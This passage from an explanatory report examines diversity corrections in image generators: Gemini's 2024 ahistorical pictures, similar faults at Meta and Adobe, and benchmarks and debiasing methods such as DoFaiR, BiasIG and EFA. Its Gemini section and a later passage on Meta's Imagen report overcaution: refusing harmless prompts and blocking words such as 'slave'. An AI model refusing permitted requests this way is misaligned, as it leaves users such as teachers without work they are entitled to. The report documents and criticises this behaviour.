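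| The crew of Apollo 11 | A white man, a Black man and a woman | Three white men |

The Founding Father pictures come from a viral social media post that the Post described, and Robertson published the pictures of soldiers and senators. The Apollo example also comes from social media and appears in Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*.

Robertson objects that the pictures of women senators are inaccurate and also hide the discrimination that kept women out of the Senate. The first woman senator took office in 1922, but the pictures show women serving a century earlier. A patch meant to counter the effects of exclusion can therefore hide the exclusion itself.

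Gemini didn't make these errors every time. On February 21, Robertson asked for "the Founding Fathers" and got almost exclusively white men. Before Google switched the feature off, a Post reporter tried six prompts about present-day people, including an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and Gemini drew white people for all of them. Google said it wanted a range of people for open prompts like these. Google may already have been changing the system by then, or the patch may have responded only to certain wording, as DALL-E 3's seemed to respond to "a group of". The Post said it was unclear how widespread the problem was, and none of these reports measured an error rate.

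Gemini also refused harmless requests. The Washington Times (2024) reported that it would depict Black, American Indian and Asian people on request but declined to depict white people. According to the Daily Dot, it refused one user's prompt on the grounds that focusing on the happiness of specific racial groups could reinforce stereotypes, although the user claimed to get a result for "happy black people". It also objected to "ideal nuclear family" on the grounds that an ideal family is subjective. The desktop version refused Robertson's request for "an American president from the 1800s".

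Google acknowledged on February 21 that Gemini was "missing the mark" on some historical images, and the next morning it paused all pictures of people. On February 23, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's explanation. Raghavan, a senior vice president, named two causes:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
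- The model had become far more cautious than Google intended, and it treated some harmless prompts as sensitive.

He wrote that Google hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group. A user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture, while someone who asks for a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. Google publicly drew this distinction between constrained and underspecified prompts only after the launch.

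Other executives were blunter. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in a letter quoted by Fortune (2024) that the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". Fortune also reported that co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the image errors mostly on a lack of thorough testing. His explanation is plausible, since "the Founding Fathers" is an obvious test prompt and even a few grids of images would probably have revealed the problem.

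Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on February 26 that Google planned to bring the feature back within weeks. It returned six months later, in August 2024, when Google moved Gemini to a new image model, Imagen 3, and let paying customers make pictures of people again, starting in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better sets of test prompts and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. It also rules out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors. Imagen 3 reached non-paying users that October, but BGR found that they still couldn't generate pictures of people. Google began to lift that restriction in February 2025, a year after the pause.

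### What Google confirmed and what others inferred

Google confirmed that it had tuned Gemini to produce a range of people, but it didn't explain how. "Tuning" could mean training the image model further, instructing the language model that handles the request, or both. Google declined to answer the Post's questions, and the Associated Press, in a report carried by WSVN, called Raghavan's account a partial explanation.

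Most outsiders concluded that Gemini was adding diversity terms to users' prompts. Ars Technica wrote that it seemed to insert words such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before the text reached the image model. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* treats the rewriting as established, but an essay published by the Australian Academy of the Humanities says nobody outside Google knows for certain.

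The inference has decent support. Robertson reports that Gemini introduced its pictures of nineteenth-century senators as "diverse", although the prompt didn't ask for diversity. The language model was therefore apparently working with that idea before or while the pictures were made. Ars Technica also mentions an X user who claimed to have got Gemini to describe the process, but this is weaker evidence because a language model can invent a description of its own instructions.

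Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, described two possible mechanisms to the Post. Google might have been adding terms to the prompt, perhaps at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have been generating more pictures than it showed, say ten, and putting those with darker-skinned people first.

Re-ordering alone is unlikely to explain the Founding Fathers pictures. Suppose that Imagen 2, without any correction, drew a person of colour in 5% of such pictures. A batch of ten would then include at least one 40% of the time, but it would include the four needed to fill a grid only about 0.1% of the time. Words added to the prompt could easily produce four. Re-ordering would work much better for "a chef", because the model's uncorrected pictures of chefs probably vary more.

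Outsiders know even less about why Gemini refused some prompts. Platformer attributes the refusals to the prompt rewriting, while Raghavan lists them as a separate fault that developed "over time", without saying what changed. The two faults could also have combined, for instance if a safety check blocked a racial term that Gemini itself had added, but no published evidence confirms this.

Google could have fixed a faulty instruction by adding an exception for historical subjects, as Ars Technica suggested, but a fault in the image model's weights would have required more training. The six-month wait doesn't establish which fault it was, because Google replaced the image model and expanded its tests in the same period.

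### Similar pictures from Meta and Adobe

On March 1, a week after the pause, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported similar results from Imagine, the image generator in Instagram and Facebook messages. Many of its pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group. The prompt "a group of people in American colonial times" produced Asian women, and a request for a group of popes produced Black popes. Meta didn't immediately comment. A few days later, PetaPixel's *Meta's AI Image Generator Accused of Making 'Woke' Pictures Like Google* (2024) found signs that Meta might have fixed the problem over the weekend.

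Axios also asked for "Professional American football players" and got only women in football uniforms. Raghavan had used "football players" as an example of a prompt that should produce a range of people. That is reasonable, but it is also reasonable to call the all-women result an error, because "Professional American" narrows the prompt to a profession made up almost entirely of men, while leaving race open. A rule that looks for dates or famous names would miss this kind of limit.

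Adobe's Firefly made many of the same errors. *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) describes tests for the news site Semafor in which Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. Adobe conceded that the pictures were "inadvertently off base". It added that Firefly isn't meant for photorealistic depictions of historical events and that retraining or adjusted filters could correct such errors. Benzinga's own test of Firefly had mixed results.

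A different fault appeared when Albergotti asked for a comic-book character who was an old white man. Only one of the four pictures showed an old white man, and the others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. The prompt stated the traits, so the system didn't need to know any history to get them right. An Adobe customer had complained about almost the same thing in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini episode.

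Firefly's stated aim of reflecting the user's region could explain some of these pictures, though Adobe hasn't said so. If the software applied an American demographic mix to every prompt from an American user, it would put Black soldiers in the German army of 1945. A target based on the user's location will be wrong whenever the picture is set somewhere else.

The Meta and Adobe cases are relevant to a dispute about why Gemini failed. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, blamed a left-wing culture inside Google. Albergotti blamed a technical limitation, saying that models could not reliably distinguish cases where their designers wanted variety from cases where they wanted historical accuracy. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but the Google staff working on it probably hadn't had the resources to solve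 it properly in the time available.

Three companies with different training data and reputations made the same mistake within weeks, which counts against an explanation specific to Google. But it doesn't rule out shared attitudes across the industry, and neither Axios nor Albergotti reports that the other companies' tools refused to draw white people. Thompson's argument is more persuasive about Google's refusals than about the soldiers. The political reaction focused mainly on Google, and people later used the pictures to argue for new US rules on AI.

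### A benchmark of 756 historical groups

Reporters had shown that these errors happened, but not how often. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, made the first systematic measurement. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, each of which pairs a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. They built and used it as follows:

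1. GPT-4o, a language model, listed events from different periods and cultures, along with types of participant.
2. Software searched Wikipedia for passages about who those participants were.
3. GPT-4o read the passages and recorded which racial or gender group was the largest and which groups were present at all.
4. The image model received the prompt "Generate an image depicting faces of the representative people among the [participants] in [event]".
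5. A classifier called FairFace found the faces in the picture and assigned each one a gender and one of seven racial categories.
6. The software compared the groups in the picture with the groups in the record.

Of the 756 cases, 600 concern race and 156 concern gender. Two people checked 100 of the race cases and judged about 92.5% of the labels correct. At that rate, roughly 45 of the 600 race cases would be mislabeled.

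The most useful score is accuracy on involved groups, which is the share of the seven racial categories that the picture depicts correctly, either by showing a group that was there or by omitting one that wasn't. If the record lists only white people and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, five of the seven categories are correct, or 71%. A second score, for excess diversity, is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the record, divided by seven. In this example it is (3 − 1)/7, or 29%.

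The two scores together reveal which kind of mistake a model makes. With *W* for the average number of groups that a picture wrongly includes and *M* for the average number it wrongly omits,

accuracy = 1 − (*W* + *M*)/7

excess diversity = (*W* − *M*)/7

Wan and colleagues tested two diversity instructions on DALL-E 3. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other was the "irrespective of" phrase from Bansal and colleagues' experiments. The table gives their race results, with *W* and *M* calculated from the published scores:

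| Added to the prompt | Accuracy on involved groups | Excess diversity | Groups wrongly included (*W*) | Groups wrongly omitted (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% | 19.0% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| "Diverse" instruction | 56.6% | 28.4% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| "Irrespective" instruction | 56.4% | 31.0% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| "Diverse" plus retrieved facts | 68.6% | 15.0% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| "Irrespective" plus retrieved facts | 69.5% | 14.4% | 1.6 | 0.6 |

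Each instruction lowered accuracy by about eight points. On average, the instructions added more than one group that hadn't been present in the historical setting for every two pictures, and they only slightly reduced the number of groups wrongly left out.

Even without any added wording, DALL-E 3's average picture got about two and a half of the seven categories wrong. Tossing a coin for each category would score 50%. The diversity instructions lowered accuracy further, but removing them would not have made DALL-E 3's pictures of history reliable. Stable Diffusion 2.0 started at a similar level, 63.7%, and fell to 60.8% or 58.6%, depending on the instruction.

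Some of the excess diversity in the first row ("nothing added") could still come from OpenAI's own patch. Wan and colleagues used DALL-E 3 with its default settings, and Baum and Villasenor had found that its expanded prompts for groups could include "a diverse group".

FairFace's mistakes probably also lower every score. If a picture contains ten white faces and the classifier mislabels 5% of faces, there is a 40% chance that it assigns at least one face to a group that isn't in the picture. Such errors affect all the rows, so the drop of eight points is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

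Adding variety often made pictures less accurate, but not always. Averaged over the two instructions, DALL-E 3 showed more racial groups in 54.7% of the race cases. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all race cases. In the remaining cases where variety increased, accuracy held steady or improved, as it should when the real group was more varied than the model's default.

Two other sets of figures are less useful. The paper's gender table has identical numbers for Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 under one of the instructions, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake. The race score for the largest group in each picture fell from 77.4% to about 72%, but this is hard to interpret because, under the published formula, a picture with the wrong largest group still gets five of the seven categories right and scores 71%.

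### Adding facts to the prompt

Wan and colleagues' remedy, fact-augmented intervention, keeps the diversity instruction but adds information about who belonged to the historical group. In one version, a language model supplies facts about the group from its training. In the other, software retrieves Wikipedia passages and a language model turns them into instructions for the image model.

Retrieval raised accuracy to about 69%, a few points above the result with no diversity instruction. Relying on the language model's own knowledge was less dependable, giving 66.1% with the "diverse" instruction and 60.9% with the "irrespective" one. Telling the model to think step by step gave 64.8% and 62.9%. Wan and colleagues found that the model could correctly work out that only men had taken part in an event and then plan how to change that, because the instruction called for diversity.

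The comparison favours retrieval, because the method searches Wikipedia the same way the researchers did when they built the answer key. A misleading passage could introduce the same error into both the prompt and the expected answer. A fairer test would use labels from historians or from sources the method can't search.

Even with that advantage, the pictures were wrong on more than two of the seven categories on average. Supplying the facts doesn't ensure that the image model follows them, and FairFace would misclassify some faces even in a perfect picture. The method also needs an image model that can handle long prompts. In early trials, Stable Diffusion failed to produce meaningful pictures from them, so Wan and colleagues ran this part only on DALL-E 3.

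DoFaiR contains only historical groups, so it doesn't test how the same system would handle the prompt "a doctor". If the system retrieved statistics on American doctors, it would in effect make the workforce the target, even though no one had decided that the workforce was the right standard. A product would first have to recognise whether facts constrain who the prompt can depict, and use them as a limit only when they do.

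### Whether better context is enough

In 2024, Albergotti expected the problem to shrink as models got better at interpreting language. A model that could identify when a prompt meant the real Founding Fathers, and depict them accurately, wouldn't need a special rule for them. On this view, the Gemini pictures were a temporary fault of systems that combined a crude instruction with an image model that handled context poorly.

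OpenAI's March 2025 tests provide good evidence for this view. Alongside its figures on demographic skew, the company reported an automated test for "ahistorical and unrealistic" output, with prompts such as "the founding fathers" and "a stereotypical Indian person". The score is how often the people's traits match the expected ones. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and 4o image generation scored 97%, so the newer model made fewer than half as many errors.

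A high score on this test alone would prove little, since a model that always drew white men would do very well on the Founding Fathers. But 4o image generation improved on DALL-E 3 both on this test and on open prompts, where its images were less skewed. A rule applied to every prompt alike can't improve both results, because strengthening or weakening it helps one kind of prompt and hurts the other.

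DALL-E 3's 92% on OpenAI's test isn't directly comparable to its 65% on DoFaiR. OpenAI used only cases where everyone should share the same trait, while DoFaiR includes mixed groups and checks seven racial categories in every picture. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of prompts or the full list, so outsiders can't tell how obscure the subjects were. Obscurity matters because the Founding Fathers are easier to depict correctly than the participants in a little-known event.

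An accuracy of 97% also leaves room for visible mistakes, and the Gemini controversy grew out of a handful of wrong pictures. If errors were independent, 11% of users who made four pictures would see at least one error, compared with 28% at DALL-E 3's rate. Baum and Villasenor cite a figure of more than 34 million AI-generated images a day across all tools in December 2023. If one in a thousand of those showed a historical group with a fixed demographic make-up, a 3% error rate would still produce about 1,000 wrong pictures a day.

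Newer products can look up facts. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about the request before drawing. This mode resembles Wan and colleagues' retrieval method, but it is built into the product and available for any subject. It should help most with obscure events, which the model may know little about. But the card reports results only for content that breaks OpenAI's policies, not for demographic skew or historical accuracy, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

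Context also has to include what the user wants. OpenAI excludes prompts that state a person's traits from its test, and says the model should follow them even when the result is historically inaccurate. A theatre that asks for a poster of a Black George Washington should get one. The same rule applies to Albergotti's request for an old white man. A system that searched the web for historical facts could still get that request wrong if it diversified traits the user had specified.

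### Groups that really were mixed

OpenAI's test leaves out historical groups whose members differed demographically. By the end of the American Civil War, for example, about 10% of the men who had served in the Union army were Black. Because the test is limited to uniform groups, it would not detect the error if a model drew only white Union soldiers or made half of them Black.

As with doctors, either error would show only in the shares across many pictures. Even if a generator drew each soldier independently at the true rate, 66% of pictures of four soldiers would include no Black man (0.9⁴).

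DoFaiR includes mixed groups, but it scores each picture separately and checks only whether each group is present. A picture of four white Union soldiers would lose a point for omitting Black soldiers, even though an accurate picture of four soldiers would usually omit them too. A picture of one white soldier and three Black soldiers would lose no points. Training a model to do well on this measure would push it to put every recorded group into every picture.

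Tests that score only finished pictures also miss refusals. Axios found that Meta's Imagine, inside Instagram, blocked prompts with words such as "Nazi" and "slave". A product that refuses to draw German soldiers can't draw them inaccurately, so refusing helps its score. But a teacher who wants an illustration for a lesson on slavery gets nothing. The pause in February 2024 had the same effect on a larger scale, and it kept Gemini out of DoFaiR because Wan and colleagues couldn't use Gemini to generate people.

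For many historical groups, no record gives demographic shares that an auditor could compare with the generated images. Archaeologists have evidence that Black people lived in Britain in the Viking era, as the Post noted when it discussed Gemini's images of Vikings, but no census counted them. A Black man in a Viking-era British town is possible, but a town where half the people are Black is very unlikely. An auditor would have to judge where to set the tolerance between those two cases, and historians could reasonably disagree.

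## Side effects on other traits and on image quality

Image models learn links between traits, which researchers call entanglement, so correcting one trait can change others. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Stable Diffusion drew men from a narrow range of racial backgrounds. Two earlier correction methods produced more Black and Indian men, but they also changed the materials and style of the houses, and for some groups the homes looked poor or run-down. An audit that counted only the men's race would have recorded an improvement and missed the changes to the houses.

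Traits become entangled because models learn which traits appear together in their training data. Suppose a training set has plenty of tennis players of both sexes but only a few pictures captioned "South Asian tennis player", and nine in ten of those show men. The model will then associate that caption with men, even if the other tennis pictures are balanced by sex. Models learn stereotyped combinations the same way. If most photographs captioned with a country's name show villages, prompts that include the name will tend to produce villages.

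Model-level patches can also shift traits they weren't meant to change. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) steered a model of celebrity faces to balance the numbers of people with and without glasses, and the gender mix changed too.

### Balancing race can unbalance gender

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, measured the tennis case on SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL. They compared the plain prompt "tennis player" with versions that named a race:

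| Race named in the prompt | Women in the images |
|---|---|
| None | 50.9% |
| White | 56.3% |
| Black | 40.0% |
| East Asian | 35.3% |
| South Asian | 21.9% |

Suppose a prompt-level patch adds each of the four terms to a quarter of the requests. With *r* for race, the share of women is

P(woman) = Σ P(*r*) × P(woman | *r*)

The patch sets the first factor and leaves the second as the model learned it:

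0.25 × (56.3% + 40.0% + 35.3% + 21.9%) ≈ 38.4%

If the model followed every racial term, the patch would produce equal shares of each race, but the share of women would fall from about half to 38%. Only 5.5% of pictures would show South Asian women, compared with 19.5% for South Asian men.

Luo and colleagues say the gender balance stayed intact for every group except South Asians, but their figures also show clear majorities of men among Black and East Asian players. Four of the five percentages match whole numbers of images out of 320, so each was probably calculated from about 320 images, with a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The rise for white players could be due to chance, but the three falls are too large for that. Luo and colleagues suspect that the training data contain few South Asian sportswomen, but they didn't check.

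Naming one trait in a prompt can skew others. *RespoDiff* (2025) cites earlier work in which 96% of the images for "a Native American person" showed men. Tests with CompBias, the occupation benchmark used to test FairPro, also found this effect.

A patch can avoid this problem by naming gender as well, as DALL-E 3's old rule did. But each added trait multiplies the number of combinations. Two genders, four races and three age groups make 24, more than a set of 20 pictures can cover, and the patch would still leave body type, clothing and surroundings to the model.

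Checking each trait separately can also miss an imbalance. Suppose a set of 20 pictures shows five white women, five Black women, five East Asian men and five South Asian men. It has equal shares by gender and equal shares by race, but no Asian women and no white or Black men.

### Two kinds of bias in BiasIG

The tennis figures come from BiasIG, a benchmark of 47,040 prompts built from 179 occupations, 11 sets of social relations such as husband and wife, and 12 pairs of opposites such as rich and poor. Some prompts leave gender, race and age open, and others specify them. Luo and colleagues generated eight images per prompt and labelled them with a vision-language model further trained on photographs of faces. The model's labels were 97.9% accurate on average on a check set of 1,000 generated images.

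For open prompts, they compare the mix of people in the images, **p**, with a target mix, **q**. The target comes from US labour statistics for occupations and from world population figures for other prompts. The score is

*S* = ½ × (1 + **p**·**q** / (‖**p**‖ ‖**q**‖))

A perfect match scores 100%, and the score can't fall below 50% because shares can't be negative. The score stays high even when the skew is severe. For example, a set containing only men scores 85% when the target is equal shares of men and women.

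A second measure, the manifestation factor, separates two kinds of bias. Luo and colleagues call the first ignorance, where one group dominates whatever the subject. For example, a model might draw mostly white people for both "a rich person" and "a poor person". The second is discrimination, where a model ties groups to good or bad concepts, such as by drawing too many white people as rich and too few as poor.

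The factor starts at 0.5. For each pair of prompts, *p* is a group's share of the images for the favourable prompt and *q* its share for the unfavourable one, while *p*′ and *q*′ are the targets. Leaving out the weights, the size of the adjustment is

α = (*p* − *p*′)² + (*q* − *q*′)²

The software subtracts α if both shares miss their targets in the same direction and adds α if they miss in opposite directions. Suppose the target is 50% white people for both prompts. A model that drew 80% white people for "rich" and 70% for "poor" would lower the factor by 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13, before averaging over all the pairs. A model that drew 80% for "rich" and 30% for "poor" would raise it by the same amount.

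This rule can misclassify a strong association. If 95% of the rich people and 51% of the poor people were white, both shares would be above the target, so the rule would count the case as ignorance even though the model clearly links whiteness with wealth.

Luo and colleagues tested eight open models, none newer than 2024, and applied three correction methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two were Fair Diffusion and Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning. The third, PreciseDebias, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt. The table gives both measures as percentages, so 50 is the midpoint of the manifestation factor:

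| | Score on open prompts | Gain in score | Manifestation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.6 | – | 64.0 |
| With Fair Diffusion | 89.2 | 2.9% | 58.3 |
| With PreciseDebias | 93.4 | 7.8% | 57.6 |
| With fine-tuning | 92.3 | 6.5% | 55.9 |

The gains look small because the scale is compressed. The original model fell 13.4 points short of a perfect score. PreciseDebias closed about half of that gap, fine-tuning about 42% and Fair Diffusion about 19%. All three methods also weakened the link between groups and favourable or unfavourable concepts, but none brought the factor down to 50.

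All eight uncorrected models leaned towards discrimination, with factors between 62.5 and 65.7. For "an attractive person", the five models with published figures generated young people at least 99% of the time and white people 79–100% of the time. Luo and colleagues conclude that a shortage of pictures of some groups can't be the only cause. They point to PixArt-Σ, which was trained on far fewer images and had the lowest score on open prompts (82.4), but had a typical factor of 64.9. One model is weak evidence for a general claim about data, though the same lean in all eight makes the claim more plausible.

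Distillation, which speeds up image generation by training a model to reproduce a slower model's results in fewer steps, can also make the output less balanced. SDXL scored 89.3 on open prompts, while its distilled versions scored 87.8 (SDXL-Turbo), 86.9 (LCM-SDXL) and 85.8 (SDXL-Lightning). Luo and colleagues didn't distil a corrected model, so we don't know how much of a correction would remain. A developer would have to repeat the audit after distillation.

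### Corrections that don't reach the picture

Models in Luo and colleagues' tests failed to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife" but could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife. The prompt stated both people's traits, so how common either couple is in real life is irrelevant. The evidence for this pair is sample pictures rather than a failure rate, but all eight models struggled with prompts about social relations.

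Counting people by gender and race can miss this kind of failure. If a model swaps the races of the husband and wife, the picture still shows one man, one woman, one East Asian person and one white person. To catch the swap, auditors would have to check which traits each person has.

*ViSAGe* (2024), a study of 135 identity groups, uses the term "stereotypical pull" for the underlying tendency of models to revert to stereotyped depictions of a group even when the prompt explicitly describes something else. Dai and colleagues' results for Qwen-Image suggest that this newer system has the same weakness.

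Working inside the model doesn't necessarily solve this. The method in *Debias Anything* steers each picture towards a group described in ordinary sentences. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced the gender discrepancy for occupations from 0.564 to 0.200, but male nurses were still hard to produce. D'Audiffret and colleagues explain that guidance can only push towards images the model can make.

### Stereotyped clothing and objects

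Images that do show the added group can still stereotype it. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for images of people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 images overall, but in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia.

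Some people wear such clothes every day, so these figures aren't error rates. The sports pictures are stronger evidence. In 15.9% of them, someone was jogging or playing soccer in unsuitable clothing, such as formal or traditional dress. The newer Gemini model produced such pictures more often than DALL-E 3 (18.2% against 13.6%).

*Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) reports a similar contrast in Stable Diffusion's images. Americans and Britons wore clothes suited to each activity, while people from countries in the Global South wore much the same outfit whatever they were doing.

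People from the countries depicted have noticed this too. For *Back to the Communities* (2025), groups in several countries judged pictures of their own cultures. Participants from Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Uganda recognised the clothes as theirs but repeatedly said they were too heavily patterned and didn't match current fashion. Some groups also saw elements of other countries' cultures mixed in.

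The language model that rewrites the prompt can cause part of the problem. For a Saudi couple cooking at home, DALL-E 3's rewritten prompt added "traditional Saudi Arabian attire", a traditional dish and geometric patterns in the kitchen. Alsudais found the word "traditional" in the rewritten prompts for 50.3% of DALL-E 3's images that showed traditional Saudi clothing, and for 16.6% of the rest.

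Automatic quality checks may give stereotyped images higher scores. Alsudais used CLIP and two other models to score how well each image matched its prompt. Images with traditional clothing scored higher when the prompt named the country, but this advantage weakened or reversed when it didn't. Many tests of correction methods also use CLIP to check that images still match their prompts. If the prompt names a group, a method could score well by making the group look more stereotyped.

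The associations extend to pictures without people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced SODA, an audit that compares images from a plain request, such as one for a car, with images from requests for a car "for women" or "for Black people". They tested GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and SDXL on cars, laptops, backpacks, cups and teddy bears. Each model generated 20 images for each of nine prompts per object, 2,700 in total, and GPT-4o recorded features such as colour and shape.

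In 193 cases, all 20 images for a group shared the same value for a feature. Imagen's cars were always red for women and charcoal grey for men. GPT Image-1's teddy bears were always chocolate brown for Black people, and its cups for the elderly were always sippy cups. With eight features per object, 193 is about a fifth of the possible cases. Some may be harmless, such as a uniform background.

Choi and colleagues also measured how much each group's objects differed from those for the plain prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.235 for middle-aged people and 0.328 for the elderly, which suggests that the default product is designed for someone middle-aged. The averages for white, Asian and Black people were 0.261, 0.268 and 0.278. With 20 images per prompt, these are too close to give much support to their claim that the default is also designed for white people.

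Diversity instructions could introduce the same associations because they put similar words into the prompt, though neither Alsudais nor Choi and colleagues tested a patch. A set of 20 doctors with five from each of four groups would meet an equal-shares target even if the white doctors all stood in modern hospitals and the others in village clinics.

### Keeping the correction on the person

Park, Lee and colleagues propose entanglement-free attention (EFA), which tries to change the person and leave everything else alone. Like EquiSteer, it works on the cross-attention layers. Ordinarily, each patch of the picture gives every word of the prompt a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the patch receives the weighted mix of the words' numbers. EFA adds the words for one group, such as "female person", to that list:

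softmax([*QK*ᵀ/√*d*, *A*]) × [*V*, *V*ₐ]

The first bracket holds the scores for the user's words, followed by *A*, the scores for the group's words. The softmax function turns all these scores into weights. The second bracket holds the numbers for the user's words, *V*, and for the group's words, *V*ₐ. A small added network predicts *A* separately for each patch, so the group's words can have a large weight on a face and almost none on the wall behind it.

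Training teaches this network where to act:

1. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from prompts that name a group, such as "a female person", and other software marks the outline of the person in each.
2. When the prompt already names that group, training penalises any extra weight on the group's words, because no correction is needed.
3. When the prompt names a different group, the network has to help the model reconstruct the person in the picture. A penalty discourages extra weight outside the person's outline.
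4. During normal use, software picks a group at random with equal chances and applies the matching part of the network. It no longer needs the outlines.

Park, Lee and colleagues tested EFA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 36 occupations and 160 images per occupation. They measured imbalance on a scale from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single group. EFA lowered it from 0.71 to 0.06 for gender and from 0.60 to 0.04 for race. Choosing the gender in each of 160 images by a fair coin flip would also give about 0.06. The gender result was the same for prompts that included a setting, such as a workplace. The best of the four rival methods reached 0.26 for gender and 0.16 for race.

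EFA also changed the rest of the picture less than its rivals did. The researchers generated each image with and without the correction from the same starting noise and compared the two. On a measure of overall similarity, where 1 means identical, EFA scored 0.916 for gender and the rivals scored between 0.616 and 0.823.

EFA protects the background better than it protects clothing. Its training penalizes changes outside an outline of the person, but the outline includes their clothes, so the penalty can't prevent a change of outfit. The training pictures also come from the original model, and if its pictures of a group show stereotyped clothes, EFA could learn to add them. Park, Lee and colleagues report that clothing changed little when they corrected gender, but they didn't measure it separately. EFA also depends on separate cross-attention layers, which newer models such as FLUX.1-dev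 don't have.

### The cost of balancing several traits

The same experiments give the most direct evidence on whether correcting two traits has worse side effects than correcting one. In the table, similarity measures how closely each picture matches the uncorrected version, so higher is better. Drift measures how much the method changed images for 14,926 prompts that involve no people. An ideal correction would leave these images unchanged, so lower is better.

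| | Similarity: gender | Similarity: race | Similarity: both | Drift: gender | Drift: race | Drift: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Algebra | 0.823 | 0.839 | 0.805 | 2.41 | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| UCE | 0.757 | 0.787 | 0.702 | 11.65 | 5.16 | 6.57 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.709 | 0.746 | 1.92 | 4.12 | 4.26 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.616 | 0.584 | 0.466 | 15.78 | 21.66 | 41.65 |
| EFA | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.853 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

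(UCE edits the weights of the cross-attention layers. Concept Algebra and Interpret Diffusion steer the model as it generates the image. Fine-tuning is Shen and colleagues' method.)

Correcting both traits produced the lowest similarity for every method except fine-tuning, and the most drift for every method except UCE. The extra drift was usually small, but for Interpret Diffusion it was about twice the figure for race alone. Concept Algebra's low drift is less impressive because the method barely reduced the imbalance.

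Some loss of similarity is intended, since changing both a person's gender and race alters more of the picture than changing only one. Changes to the background are a fairer test of side effects. EFA's squared pixel error outside the person was roughly three to five times as large when it changed both traits as when it changed either alone, although its backgrounds still changed less than those of any competing method.

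These measures show how much a picture changed but not whether it looks worse. To assess quality, D'Audiffret and colleagues used FID, which measures the distance between generated images and a reference set, in this case a demographically balanced one. Lower scores are better. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 120.1 without correction. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning worsened this to 161.5, while *Debias Anything* improved it to between 111 and 115, depending on the trait. So correcting one trait doesn't have to lower measured quality, though part of the improvement could come from matching the mix of people in the reference set rather than from better pictures.

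A single quality score also does not always reflect a loss of variety. In one example from the celebrity-face model, d'Audiffret and colleagues found that steering gender made the faces sharper but turned them all toward the camera. They restored some of the variety in pose by adding a second term that pushes pictures away from the most typical results.

Evidence from other methods is mixed. *RespoDiff* reports that its gender and race corrections interfered with each other when combined, and that this reduced gender balance more than racial balance. Slightly strengthening the gender correction and weakening the race correction nearly restored gender balance, with little change in how well the images matched their prompts. *LightFair* (2025), which trains separate add-ons for gender and race, reports good results from loading both at once. Chen and colleagues found that FairFlow's trade-off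 between balance and quality also applied to the two traits together.

EquiSteer has been the most successful at combining corrections. Gaintseva and colleagues applied it to gender and race together, then added age and body type. These are the average distances from equal shares:

| | SANA: original | SANA: two traits | SANA: four traits | SDXL: original | SDXL: two traits | SDXL: four traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
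| Gender | 0.473 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.381 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Race | 0.237 | 0.074 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Age | 0.387 | – | 0.032 | 0.276 | – | 0.158 |
| Body type | 0.391 | – | 0.178 | 0.317 | – | 0.162 |

Gaintseva and colleagues' conclusion that the corrections don't interfere with each other holds for SDXL but not for SANA, where the racial gap grew by half when they added age and body type. They scored each trait separately, so the results don't show whether combinations such as older Asian women appeared as often as they should. They also published no image-quality scores for the combined corrections, so readers can't tell how the extra balance affected image quality.

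Quality can also differ between groups within one set of pictures. Kim and colleagues measured this gap on Stable Diffusion 2.1, correcting one trait at a time. For race, the gap was 2.06 in the original model. ENTIGEN's added phrases made the racial mix slightly more even but widened the quality gap to 3.07, while Kim and colleagues' own method narrowed it to 0.86.

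## Why biased training data is hard to correct afterwards

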